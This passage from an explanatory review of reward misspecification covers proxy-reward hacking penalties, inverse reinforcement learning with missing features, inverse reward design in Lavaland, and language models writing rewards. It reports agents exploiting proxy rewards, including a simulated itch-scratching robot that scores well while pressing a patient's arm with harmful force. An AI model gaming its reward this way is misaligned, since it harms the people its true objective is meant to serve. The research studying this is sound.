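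Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return. They tested it on several tasks, including three that Pan and colleagues had used. In their version of the diabetes task, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. The table gives median true returns over five runs.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
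|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all three environments. In traffic and diabetes, it achieved about 85% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, but in the epidemic it achieved only 16%. The epidemic proxy omits political cost, and staying near the reference policy limits how much worse an omitted feature can get but gives the agent no reason to improve it. These figures are favourable because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true return, and a designer in practice could not see the true return.

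Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, which keeps the probability of each action close to its probability under the reference policy. In the diabetes task, slightly smaller doses at each step kept the actions similar but led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Training with this kind of penalty did not improve on the reference policy in that task.

### What the reference policy never does

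A correlation measured under a reference policy can fail to reflect an omitted feature. If the reference robot never breaks a vase, a reward without a vase term can have a correlation of exactly 1 with the true reward. The factor √(1 − r²) is then zero, and so is the penalty. The bound still holds, but only for policies that stay within the states the reference policy visits, and only this restriction protects the vase.

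Trained agents do break the condition. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that policies trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues still visited such states. The method uses a neural network to estimate how unusual each state is, and that network was undertrained. Training it more made these visits much rarer.

Liu and colleagues also changed the objective, so that their agent maximises its return under the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. A second version also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the agent only has to guard against bad weights. This assumption rules out far-fetched rewards and shows which features a policy is most vulnerable to.

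The extra assumption helped when the feature list was right. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the policies against rewards that used features missing from the proxy, the general version lost little performance, while the version that relied on the list did worse.

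## What does a machine learn when the thing people care about is not on its feature list?

Machines that learn a reward from people also need the right feature list, because most of them start with a fixed list and learn only the weights. In the usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates a task and an algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrations were good choices. Demonstrations are one kind of evidence about a reward, and a designer's written reward can be another.

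### Matching an expert's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from a random policy and repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then trains an optimal policy under those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above a small number ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then has feature counts within ε of the expert's, so its return is within ε of the expert's. The number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

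All this assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. Abbeel and Ng briefly consider what happens when it isn't. If the true reward is w·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part the features cannot express, the apprentice's additional loss is at most a fixed multiple of the largest magnitude of e(s). They describe this as a graceful degradation, which is accurate if the features miss only small corrections. But if a broken vase lowers the true reward by 50 and no feature records it, e(s) is −50 wherever the vase is broken, and the bound permits an apprentice that breaks the vase every time.

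### A model of imperfect people

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that matching feature counts doesn't settle which reward or which policy to choose. Many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, including one that is zero everywhere, and many policies have the same feature counts. People also make mistakes, so there may be no useful reward under which their behaviour is exactly optimal.

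Ziebart and colleagues therefore model the person as noisily rational. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path is

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z,

where f(path) is the path's feature counts, θ is the list of weights and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Of all the distributions that match the demonstrated feature counts, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no preference between paths beyond what the counts require. To learn θ, the algorithm compares the demonstrated counts with those the model predicts and adjusts the weights until they agree. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies, with the same restriction to listed features.

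Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

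They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors, but their feature list has no direct measure of safety or stress. If drivers avoid left turns because they find them stressful, the model can only learn a penalty for left turns. That is enough to predict routes on the same roads, but a planner that used the learned penalties could choose stressful routes in a city where left turns were easy and something else was stressful.

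### Noise, or evidence about another feature

Suppose a robot's owner can cross a room in 8, 12 or 16 steps. The 8-step route goes through a vase, so the owner demonstrates the 12-step route every time. The robot's reward function has only one feature, the number of steps. To match the demonstrated average of 12 steps, the maximum-entropy model gives steps a weight of zero, which makes all three routes equally likely. The model thus treats the owner's deliberate detour as a random choice by someone who didn't mind how long the route was. A robot that acts on this reward has no reason to avoid the vase.

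Suppose there is a second feature, which records whether a route passes close to a laptop, and the laptop is beside the vase. A penalty on steps and a laptop penalty worth more than four steps together explain the demonstrations almost perfectly. The robot goes round the vase while the laptop is there. If somebody moves the laptop to another room, the robot takes the short route through the vase.

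Statisticians call the second error omitted-variable bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives it for models that score job applicants. If women are more likely to have done public service, which is relevant to the job but not on the feature list, then listed features that differ between men and women act as proxies for it. The model's scores can then be biased even if the human judgements in the training data were unbiased.

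More data of the same kind does not remove such an error. In a simulation in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), people's choices depended on the true feature values, but the learner received distorted ones. The distortion caused a bias that remained as the statistical error shrank. Testing the learned reward on more of the same data may not expose the problem either. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences well but leads to poor behaviour when an agent optimises it. Optimisation takes the agent into situations where the old correlations fail, as they do for the robot when the laptop is moved.

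Physical corrections can cause the same mistake. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay further from her. The robot has a feature for the arm's distance from the table but none for its distance from people. Her push also happens to change the arm's height, so the robot learns to move the arm closer to the table.

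### Estimating confidence along with the weights

A learner that keeps track of uncertainty over its weights is still only asking which weights are right, and never whether any of them are. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, added a way to check this. They wrote the model in terms of costs and gave it a rationality parameter β:

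P(path) is proportional to exp(−β θ·Φ(path)).

Here Φ holds the path's feature counts, and θ holds the cost of each. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the cheapest path. Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues inferred it together with the weights, as follows:

1. List the possible weights. With three features, they used 19 combinations, each scaled to length 1. The scaling matters because doubling the weights and halving β gives the same predictions, so β has no fixed meaning without it.
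2. Pair each combination with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. This gives 171 hypotheses, all equally probable at the start.
3. For each demonstration, calculate how probable it is under every hypothesis, relative to 1,500 sample paths, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. Find the most probable β for each combination of weights. If it is below a chosen threshold for all of them, raise a flag, because no weighting of the listed features explains what the person did.

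Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's "situational confidence". The room with the vase shows what it can and cannot detect.

| Listed features | Owner's route | β under the best weights | Probability of that route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8 steps, through the vase | Highest available | Nearly 100% |
| Steps | 12 steps, round the vase | Lowest available | 33% |
| Steps and laptop | 12 steps, round the vase | Highest available | Nearly 100% |

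The flag goes up in the middle row, where the detour would otherwise be mistaken for noise, but not in the last row, even though the robot has learned the wrong lesson there.

How the robot should respond to low confidence depends on the job. It could stop and ask for clarification, ignore a correction it can't explain, or keep planning with its updated beliefs. If all the probability is on β = 0, the demonstration is equally likely under every set of weights, so the robot's beliefs about the weights don't change.

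### What twelve people taught a robot arm

To test the method, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's features were the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop.

When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence and the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. Because of them, the most probable β for all 12 demonstrations together was only about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration, though the pooled weights were still correct.

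The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for this. In one arrangement, the method worked as intended, spreading probability across all the weights and concentrating it on the lowest values of β.

They repeated the task with the person in a different position. Some demonstrations now kept the cup far from the laptop as well as from the person. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop. Other participants took a short path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and these demonstrations left the robot with low confidence. When it learned from all 12 demonstrations together, the robot assigned somewhat more probability to the laptop explanation, but its confidence stayed lower than in the task where people really were avoiding the laptop.

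The instruction and the feature list were the same in both arrangements. Whether the robot detected that it lacked a feature depended on where the person was and which path they chose. Detecting a missing feature therefore depends heavily on varied demonstrations. An owner who always stands in the same place might teach the wrong lesson for a long time without any sign of trouble.

Confidence can also be low when no feature is missing. The robot's list included the cup's distance from the table, but when people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The feature added up the distance at every point along the path, so the best demonstration would have moved the cup straight down to the table and then across. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy, though all 12 together yielded the right weights with reasonably high confidence.

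### Learning less from pushes that make no sense

A correction has to change the robot's behaviour while the arm is moving, and there is no time to update a full set of hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues instead compare the person's push u with the gentlest push u* that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ says how much people mind effort. Suppose someone pushes an arm with a force of 10 newtons, made up of 8 sideways and 6 downwards, and the robot has a feature only for height. A straight downward push of 6 newtons would have lowered the arm as much, so the wasted effort is 100 − 36 = 64. If the person had pushed almost straight down with 6.1 newtons, the waste would have been about 1.2 and the estimated β about 50 times as high. The sideways effort suggests that the person wanted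 something other than a lower arm.

The robot turns this estimate into a probability that its features explain the push, and adjusts its weights less when that probability is low. To calibrate the conversion, the researchers told another 12 people what to correct, so they knew the purpose of each push. Estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the listed features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

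In a user study, 12 more participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. On those tasks, the new method ended closer to the desired behaviour than a method with fixed β (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less along the way. On the other tasks, the two methods did not differ significantly, so the extra caution did no detectable harm. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not find that the robot completed or understood the task better. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle still hasn't learned the right angle.

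### Explanations that fit too well

Bobu and colleagues regard the correlated feature as perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach, and they expect the problem to grow with the feature list. A robot with three features often can't explain what a person does, but one with three hundred, or with a neural network for a reward, will nearly always find some explanation for a single demonstration. It then needs many demonstrations in varied conditions to rule out every wrong explanation. A longer list is more likely to contain the right feature, but it also makes it harder to detect when that feature is missing.

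Low confidence also doesn't show whether the feature list is inadequate or the robot has a poor model of how people choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper packet, and a robot that wrongly infers the shopper likes flashy packaging.

### Features that the demonstrations fail to teach

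Even when a feature is on the list, a person's demonstrations may not teach the robot how much it matters. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it. Standard methods assume the person doesn't care and give distance from the laptop a low weight.

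*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models this problem by giving each feature its own rationality parameter, βᵢ. Feature i enters the model through the product βᵢθᵢφᵢ, where θᵢ is the feature's weight and φᵢ is its value. If βᵢ is close to zero, the person paid no attention to feature i, and every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well.

Their method measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If the cup's tilt is always between 2 and 4 degrees while its distance from the laptop ranges from 8 to 50 centimetres, the person was probably controlling the tilt and not the distance. What counts as a large variation depends on the feature, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible subset of features and record the resulting variances. The robot can then infer which subset the real person most probably neglected.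 A language model helps by estimating which features a typical person would care about in the task.

The robot then names the neglected feature, with a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. To learn the weights, it uses the new demonstrations for the features it named and the original ones for the rest.

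Merker and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may go untaught because it never comes into play in the training room, for instance when an obstacle always sits at the edge of the workspace. Such a feature may vary very little, so the variance test could mistake it for one that the person controlled with care.

In simulation, the method learned from ten demonstrations that neglected one of four features, then from up to five targeted ones. It recovered the true reward better than a method that requested demonstrations about randomly chosen features, whichever feature was neglected. It also did better when the demonstrations neglected two features, though by varying amounts. When the researchers added four irrelevant objects to the table, the language model filtered them out, and the method matched or beat random requests in every case.

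Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm under three conditions: the robot requested more demonstrations, first showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature it was unsure of. They measured the change in true reward on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards across the test paths.

| What the robot did before the new demonstrations | Change in reward |
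|---|---|
| Only asked for them | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The differences between naming the feature and the other conditions were statistically significant, but the gain was only about 2% of the range and depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When the robot treated old and new demonstrations alike, naming the feature produced a change of −0.017, no better than the alternatives. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature therefore seems to help largely because it identifies for the robot what the next demonstrations are about. It also influenced people, since they overwhelmingly reported emphasising the named feature, while those who had watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem.

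The researchers had also expected naming the feature to reduce participants' workload and to be the condition they liked best. Workload did not differ significantly between conditions. Five people preferred the named feature, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

### Asking people to choose

Asking for more demonstrations still relies on someone who has already found the feature hard to demonstrate. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two paths and asks which is better. It uses the diagnosis from the earlier work to sort its features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that the weights of the irrelevant ones are close to zero. It then picks the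 pair of paths whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. The two paths tend to differ in the neglected features, because those are the ones the robot is uncertain about.

In two simulated scenes, this approach scored 13.0% higher than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the robot carried a kitchen utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both its distance from a person and whether it pointed at them. But if the robot misdiagnoses a well-taught feature as neglected, it throws away good information and has to ask for it again.

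Telling the person which feature to focus on helped in the early questions but could hurt later. With one neglected feature, simulated performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers showed how to handle the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others, so its weight grew relative to theirs.

In a study with 12 participants and ten questions per task, the new way of choosing questions and the instruction about where to focus both significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. The instruction also made the questions easier to answer. Participants reported far less physical demand than the people who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study (3.8 versus 31.7 on a standard workload scale), but their overall workload was not significantly lower.

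Neither user study tested whether the robot can work out for itself what people neglected. In the first, the robot always named the right feature, and in the second, the researchers supplied the correct three groups. The evidence that it can comes mainly from simulated demonstrators, whose behavior followed the same kind of model that the method assumes.

Both methods also assume that the right feature is already on the candidate list. A robot can ask about the laptop because "distance to the laptop" is on its list. If the vase is not on the list, no pattern of variance will lead the robot to ask about it until someone teaches it a new feature. Neither method estimates whether the list as a whole explains the person's behaviour, so neither would raise Bobu and colleagues' flag. Suppose the robot asks its owner to compare two paths and to focus on the laptop, and one of the paths breaks the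 vase. If the owner chooses the other path to save the vase, the robot records a preference about the laptop.

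## Can a machine infer what its designer's features left out?

A designer usually writes a reward function with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to cross dirt and grass on its way to a target. Her reward encourages the robot to reach the target quickly and stay off the grass, and it works well on her test maps. Later the robot comes to lava, which the reward doesn't penalise. The missing penalty doesn't show that Alice is happy for the robot to drive through lava, because none of her test maps contained it.

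Inverse reward design, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, much as inverse reinforcement learning uses a demonstration. The inference takes into account the environments where the designer tried out the reward.

Most designers seem to develop rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) draws on accounts of how the rewards in eight publications were designed. In all eight, the designers had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or features by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

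### How a written reward becomes evidence

Let v be the weights the designer wrote and w the true weights. Let μ(v) be the feature counts of the robot's behaviour when it plans with v in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(v | w) is proportional to exp(β w·μ(v)).

The product w·μ(v) is the true return of the behaviour that v produces, so designers tend to write rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in training. The number β measures how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

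P(w | v) is proportional to P(w) exp(β w·μ(v)) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the probability of w before anyone reads the designer's reward. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·μ(v′)) over every reward v′ that the designer could have written.

As an example, suppose a training map has two routes to the target. One takes 4 steps and crosses a patch of grass, while the other takes 6 steps on dirt. Each step costs 1, and the grass costs either 0 or 6. Alice can write one of two rewards, one for each route, and she writes the one that sends the robot along the dirt. With β = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

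| True cost of grass | Return on grass route | Return on dirt route | Chance that Alice writes the dirt reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | 12% |
| 6 | −10 | −6 | 98% |

If the two costs were equally likely beforehand, there is now an 89% chance that grass costs 6.

Without Z(w), the robot would have learned nothing from Alice's reward. The dirt route contains no grass, so its total reward is −6 whatever the penalty for grass. All the evidence comes from the reward that Alice could have written but didn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners infer that not all are red, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

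Lava is different because no route on the training map crosses it. Its weight therefore doesn't affect any route's return and drops out of both exp(β w·μ(v)) and Z(w). If lava weights of +10 and −10 started out equally likely, they stay equally likely. A weight of zero doesn't become more likely either, even though Alice's own reward gives lava that weight.

### Two shortcuts for the normalising constant

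To calculate Z(w) exactly, the robot has to work out how it would behave under every reward the designer could have written. With six features and ten possible weights for each, that means solving a million planning problems. If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many to solve.

One shortcut is to draw N rewards v₁ to v_N at random, plan once with each, and use their feature counts for every w:

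Z(w) ≈ exp(β w·μ(w)) + Σ exp(β w·μ(vᵢ)).

The term before the sum adds the behaviour that w itself would produce. (The published formula omits the exponential there, apparently by mistake.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this term helped. One likely reason is that a random sample can miss the behaviour that w rewards most. If every sampled reward happened to send the robot along the dirt, Alice would seem to have had no other option, so her choice would give no information about grass.

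The other shortcut adds up paths instead of rewards:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w·φ(path)))^β, summed over all paths.

This is equivalent to applying the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues to imaginary demonstrations. The robot plans with Alice's reward on the training map, treats the result as β identical demonstrations by her, and infers her weights from them. β is larger when the robot assumes Alice is more reliable.

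### Planning for the worst case

A robot that is uncertain whether lava is good or bad still needs a rule for what to do when it encounters some. Suppose a route through one patch of lava takes 5 steps, a detour takes 8, and each step subtracts 1 from the reward.

| Route | Return if lava is worth +10 | Return if lava is worth −10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | +5 | −15 | −5 | −15 |
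| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its average return takes the lava route, as it would have without the inference. Planning for the average return is the same as planning with the average weights, and lava's average weight is zero, as it was in Alice's reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights and choose the path with the best worst case:

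chosen path = the path that maximises the minimum of w·φ(path) over the sampled weights w.

The worst case is −15 through the lava and −8 on the detour, so the robot takes the detour. It would do the same if the lava were really worth +10, and would then earn −8 instead of +5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, noting that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

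This protection depends on the range of weights considered at the start. If the possible lava weights had run only from −2 to +2, the worst case through the lava would have been −7 and the robot would have driven in. The training maps can't correct that range, because they contain no evidence about lava.

### Where each feature's zero lies

Worst-case planning also depends on where a feature's zero point is set, which ought not to matter. Suppose an engineer subtracts 1 from the lava feature, so that it is 0 on the lava route and −1 on the detour, instead of 1 and 0. Under either weight, the difference in return between the two routes stays the same, so the shift doesn't affect which route is better or by how much.

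But the worst cases do change. The lava route now returns −5 under both weights, while the detour returns −18 if the weight is +10 and +2 if it is −10. The lava route has the better worst case, so the robot drives through the lava. The averages are still −5 for the lava route and −8 for the detour, so the change would not affect a robot that planned for the average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the planner has to compare each path with some reference. They tried three:

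- the robot's starting state, which encourages it to stay put when it is very uncertain;
- its average feature counts in training;
- a constant that reflects how much reward all the available paths offer.

The training feature counts worked best, probably because the training and test maps were similar. In the lava example, these counts set the reference at no lava, which restores the detour. Liu and colleagues' worst-case method has a similar safeguard, because it considers only rewards that have the same average under the reference policy.

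Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found it safer to choose the worst-case weights separately at each step than once for a whole path. If a path crosses two unfamiliar terrains, the whole-path method accounts for the full danger only if a single sampled set of weights penalises both, and a small sample may not contain such a set. The step-by-step method can use one set to penalise the first terrain and another to penalise the second.

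### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested their method on simulated grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured how often robots touched lava, comparing one that took the written reward literally with others that used each of the two shortcuts.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, but lava appeared only in the test maps. Inverse reward design made the robot less likely to enter the lava.

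A second version tested stand-in features. The robot had two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agreed in training, so a reward based on either one produced the same behaviour. In the test maps, one sensor registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava if its weights favoured the first sensor. With inverse reward design, the robot allowed that either sensor might be the right one, and its worst-case planner chose targets that both sensors detected.

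In the harder versions, the robot had no lava feature. It had only 50 sensor numbers for each patch of ground, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The designer knew only about targets, dirt and grass, and either based the reward on the labels from the three-label classifier described earlier or used 1,000 labelled samples to fit a reward that was linear in the raw numbers.

With the raw numbers, the results were similar to those of the simpler versions. Many different weightings of the 50 numbers produced the right behaviour on dirt and grass. Some of these weightings gave lava a very low reward, so the worst-case planner avoided it.

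Every robot did worse with the classifier, including the one that took its reward literally. A single lava patch that the classifier labelled "target" could attract the robot. If the classifier labelled a map's five lava patches at random, there would be an 87% chance that it labelled at least one of them "target".

Inference was also harder. The robot's training behaviour depended on labels, which are not a linear function of the raw numbers, but the method searched for a linear reward over those numbers to explain that behaviour. It therefore had to find a good approximation and estimate how uncertain that approximation was. Finding a match was much easier when the designer's reward was already linear in the raw numbers.

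The main measure counted only contact with lava, so a robot that stood still would have scored perfectly. The results therefore show that the method made the robot cautious, but not how much useful work the robot gave up as a result.

### When no weighting can express the danger

Lava had no feature of its own in the harder versions, but the 50 raw numbers still distinguished it from other terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method is unlikely to work if none of the rewards it considers is close to the true one. They give the example of a robot that receives each terrain's colour as amounts of red, green and blue.

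In the drawings of Lavaland, targets are yellow, lava is red and grass is green. On a screen, pure yellow is equal parts red and green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the three colour values, the reward for a target must therefore equal the reward for lava plus the reward for grass. Although the robot can distinguish the terrains, no set of weights lets the designer penalise both lava and grass while giving targets a positive reward.

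The cup robot from earlier has a more basic problem, since none of its features changes when the vase breaks. Inverse reward design could make that robot uncertain about its existing weights, but not about the vase.

### Designers who make the same mistake

The observation model assumes that designers make random errors, and that the worse a reward is, the less likely they are to choose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that later work should also allow for systematic bias. Booth and colleagues found signs of such a bias when they asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent's goal was to be well fed for as many of 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners.

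Of these experts, 53% wrote rewards whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. They tended to score each situation by how good it seemed on its own, but an agent maximises its total reward over time. Suppose an expert gives 1 point for being fed, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being hungry and thirsty. The order is sensible, but an agent that leaves the water to eat will often become thirsty and earn nothing on the walk back, so it does better to stay at the water and never eat.

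Inverse reward design assumes that the behaviour a reward produces in training is close to what the designer wants, so with this reward it would wrongly count drinking all day as evidence of what the designer wants. Booth and colleagues still see their results as support for the method's premise that a written reward is only an observation about the true goal.

A better model of the agent might correct part of the error. In the study, 68% of the experts overfitted their rewards to the learning algorithm or settings they had chosen. An agent trained with those settings may behave well even if the reward's best policy is bad. Calculating μ(v) from the behaviour the expert saw, instead of from a near-perfect planner's behaviour, would make the inference more accurate.

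### Asking the designer to compare rewards

A written reward shows which behaviour the designer considers best in training, but reveals little about how they rank the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an assistant that books flights. Alice likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant chooses the best flight on a test list, a $7 nonstop. The assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight during testing, so she doesn't notice that her reward has no penalty for one.

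Their method asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that ignore stopovers. One would book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but by choosing the second, she shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

The method selects questions whose answers are hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the true reward were known. This avoids questions whose answers are uncertain only because Alice would be guessing. The method can also fix most of the weights and have Alice set just one or two, so she doesn't have to compare rewards that differ in many ways.

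Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on flight lists with 20 features and a grid map with 20 objects. As few as five small questions, even chosen at random, led to better choices in new environments than repeated rounds of ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the questions carefully improved the results further.

In one experiment, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the robot assumed it was a weighted sum of individual features. The robot became confident in its estimate of the reward, yet still made poor choices in new environments. When the researchers let it consider combinations, it learned much more of the true reward, even though the designer still answered questions only about weighted sums.

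The overnight flights were on Alice's test list, so the assistant could ask about them. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature, such as lava, that is absent from the training environment.

### Showing the designer new environments

The robot could learn about lava by showing the designer a map that contains some. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that searches a large set of simulated environments for the one where the designer's next reward would reveal most about the true weights. A map with the 5-step lava route and the 8-step detour would be a good choice, because the designer's reward for it would almost certainly reveal whether lava is worth +10 or −10.

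He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other vehicles and obstacles. The reward had six features, including speed, control effort and closeness to other cars. With simulated designers, the method led to better learned rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing those that looked most difficult.

They also asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards over four rounds. The rewards from their method led to the fewest failures, such as collisions, stopping and leaving the road. Some of the most useful scenes contained no recorded failure. In several, the car narrowly avoided a crash, so a search for collisions would have missed them.

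Designers can also add a feature partway through. The method then measures the new feature in the behaviour that the designer's old reward produced in each earlier environment, and repeats the inference with the longer list. But someone first has to notice that the feature is missing and provide a way to measure it.

The search can propose lava only if the simulator can generate it, and He and Dragan warn that a car may fail in situations very different from those in the development set. Covering every situation would be difficult if, as Marklund and colleagues argue, specifying a safe objective takes an impractical amount of information. They treat the designer's input as a message of k bits and prove that k is at least the amount of information the proxy reward contains about the true reward. Learning whether lava is good or bad takes one bit, so learning the same about thirty unrelated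 terrains would take thirty bits.

### Combining rewards from separate environments

Designers often find that fixing a robot's behaviour in one environment spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method that lets them write a separate reward for each environment. The method applies the observation model to each reward and multiplies the resulting likelihoods.

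Suppose a designer gives a broken vase a weight of −20 in a room with a vase and leaves it at 0 in a room without one. Averaging the two rewards would halve the penalty. Under the observation model, the second room provides no evidence about vases, so the zero has no effect.

In two studies with 90 participants in total, people used sliders to design rewards for a grid world or a robot arm. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for all of them. In new environments, the resulting robots also fell short of the best possible true return by 69.8% less. A follow-up study with five terrain types found that separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the types. When an environment contained all five, designers had to balance all of them at once even when writing separate rewards.

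Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired path in advance so that everyone aimed for the same behaviour. The studies therefore tested how well people could choose weights, but not whether they would think of a missing concern.

Two written rewards may also conflict. If at least one doesn't fit the model of how designers write rewards, multiplying their likelihoods can make every possible true reward look very unlikely, and the final probabilities may be meaningless. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, propose mixing behaviours instead. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates some paths under one reward and some under the other, then looks for a single reward that would explain the mix. It repeats this with different proportions to build a range of possible rewards.

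A robot following any reward in this range provably does at least as well, by the true reward, as it would under the worse of the two original rewards. But if the robot would break the vase equally often under both original rewards, it would break it just as often under every reward in the range.

A variant of the method also mixes the rewards weight by weight. In one test, the first reward gave 3 points for cake, the second gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. Under the original method, the robot considered only cake and toast, so it turned its flour into dough, which can be made into either. Under the variant, it allowed for the possibility that both 3s were mistakes and only the pasta mattered, so it saved its flour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since the more a robot allows for errors in its rewards, the less it can learn from them about what to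 do.

### Uses with language models

A language model can now take Alice's place as the designer. It writes a reward as code, a robot trains on that reward in simulation, and the model revises the code after receiving feedback. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such systems. Most of their rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. This is close to the process that inverse reward design assumes, so a robot could treat the final code as evidence in the same way.

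But inverse reward design also assumes that whoever approves a reward can recognise bad behaviour in training. In one simulation from the comparison, a robot scratched a patient's itch and scored well on the environment's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Someone watching a video could easily miss this, because force is hard to see. If that person approved the reward, inverse reward design would count the approval as evidence that the force was acceptable.

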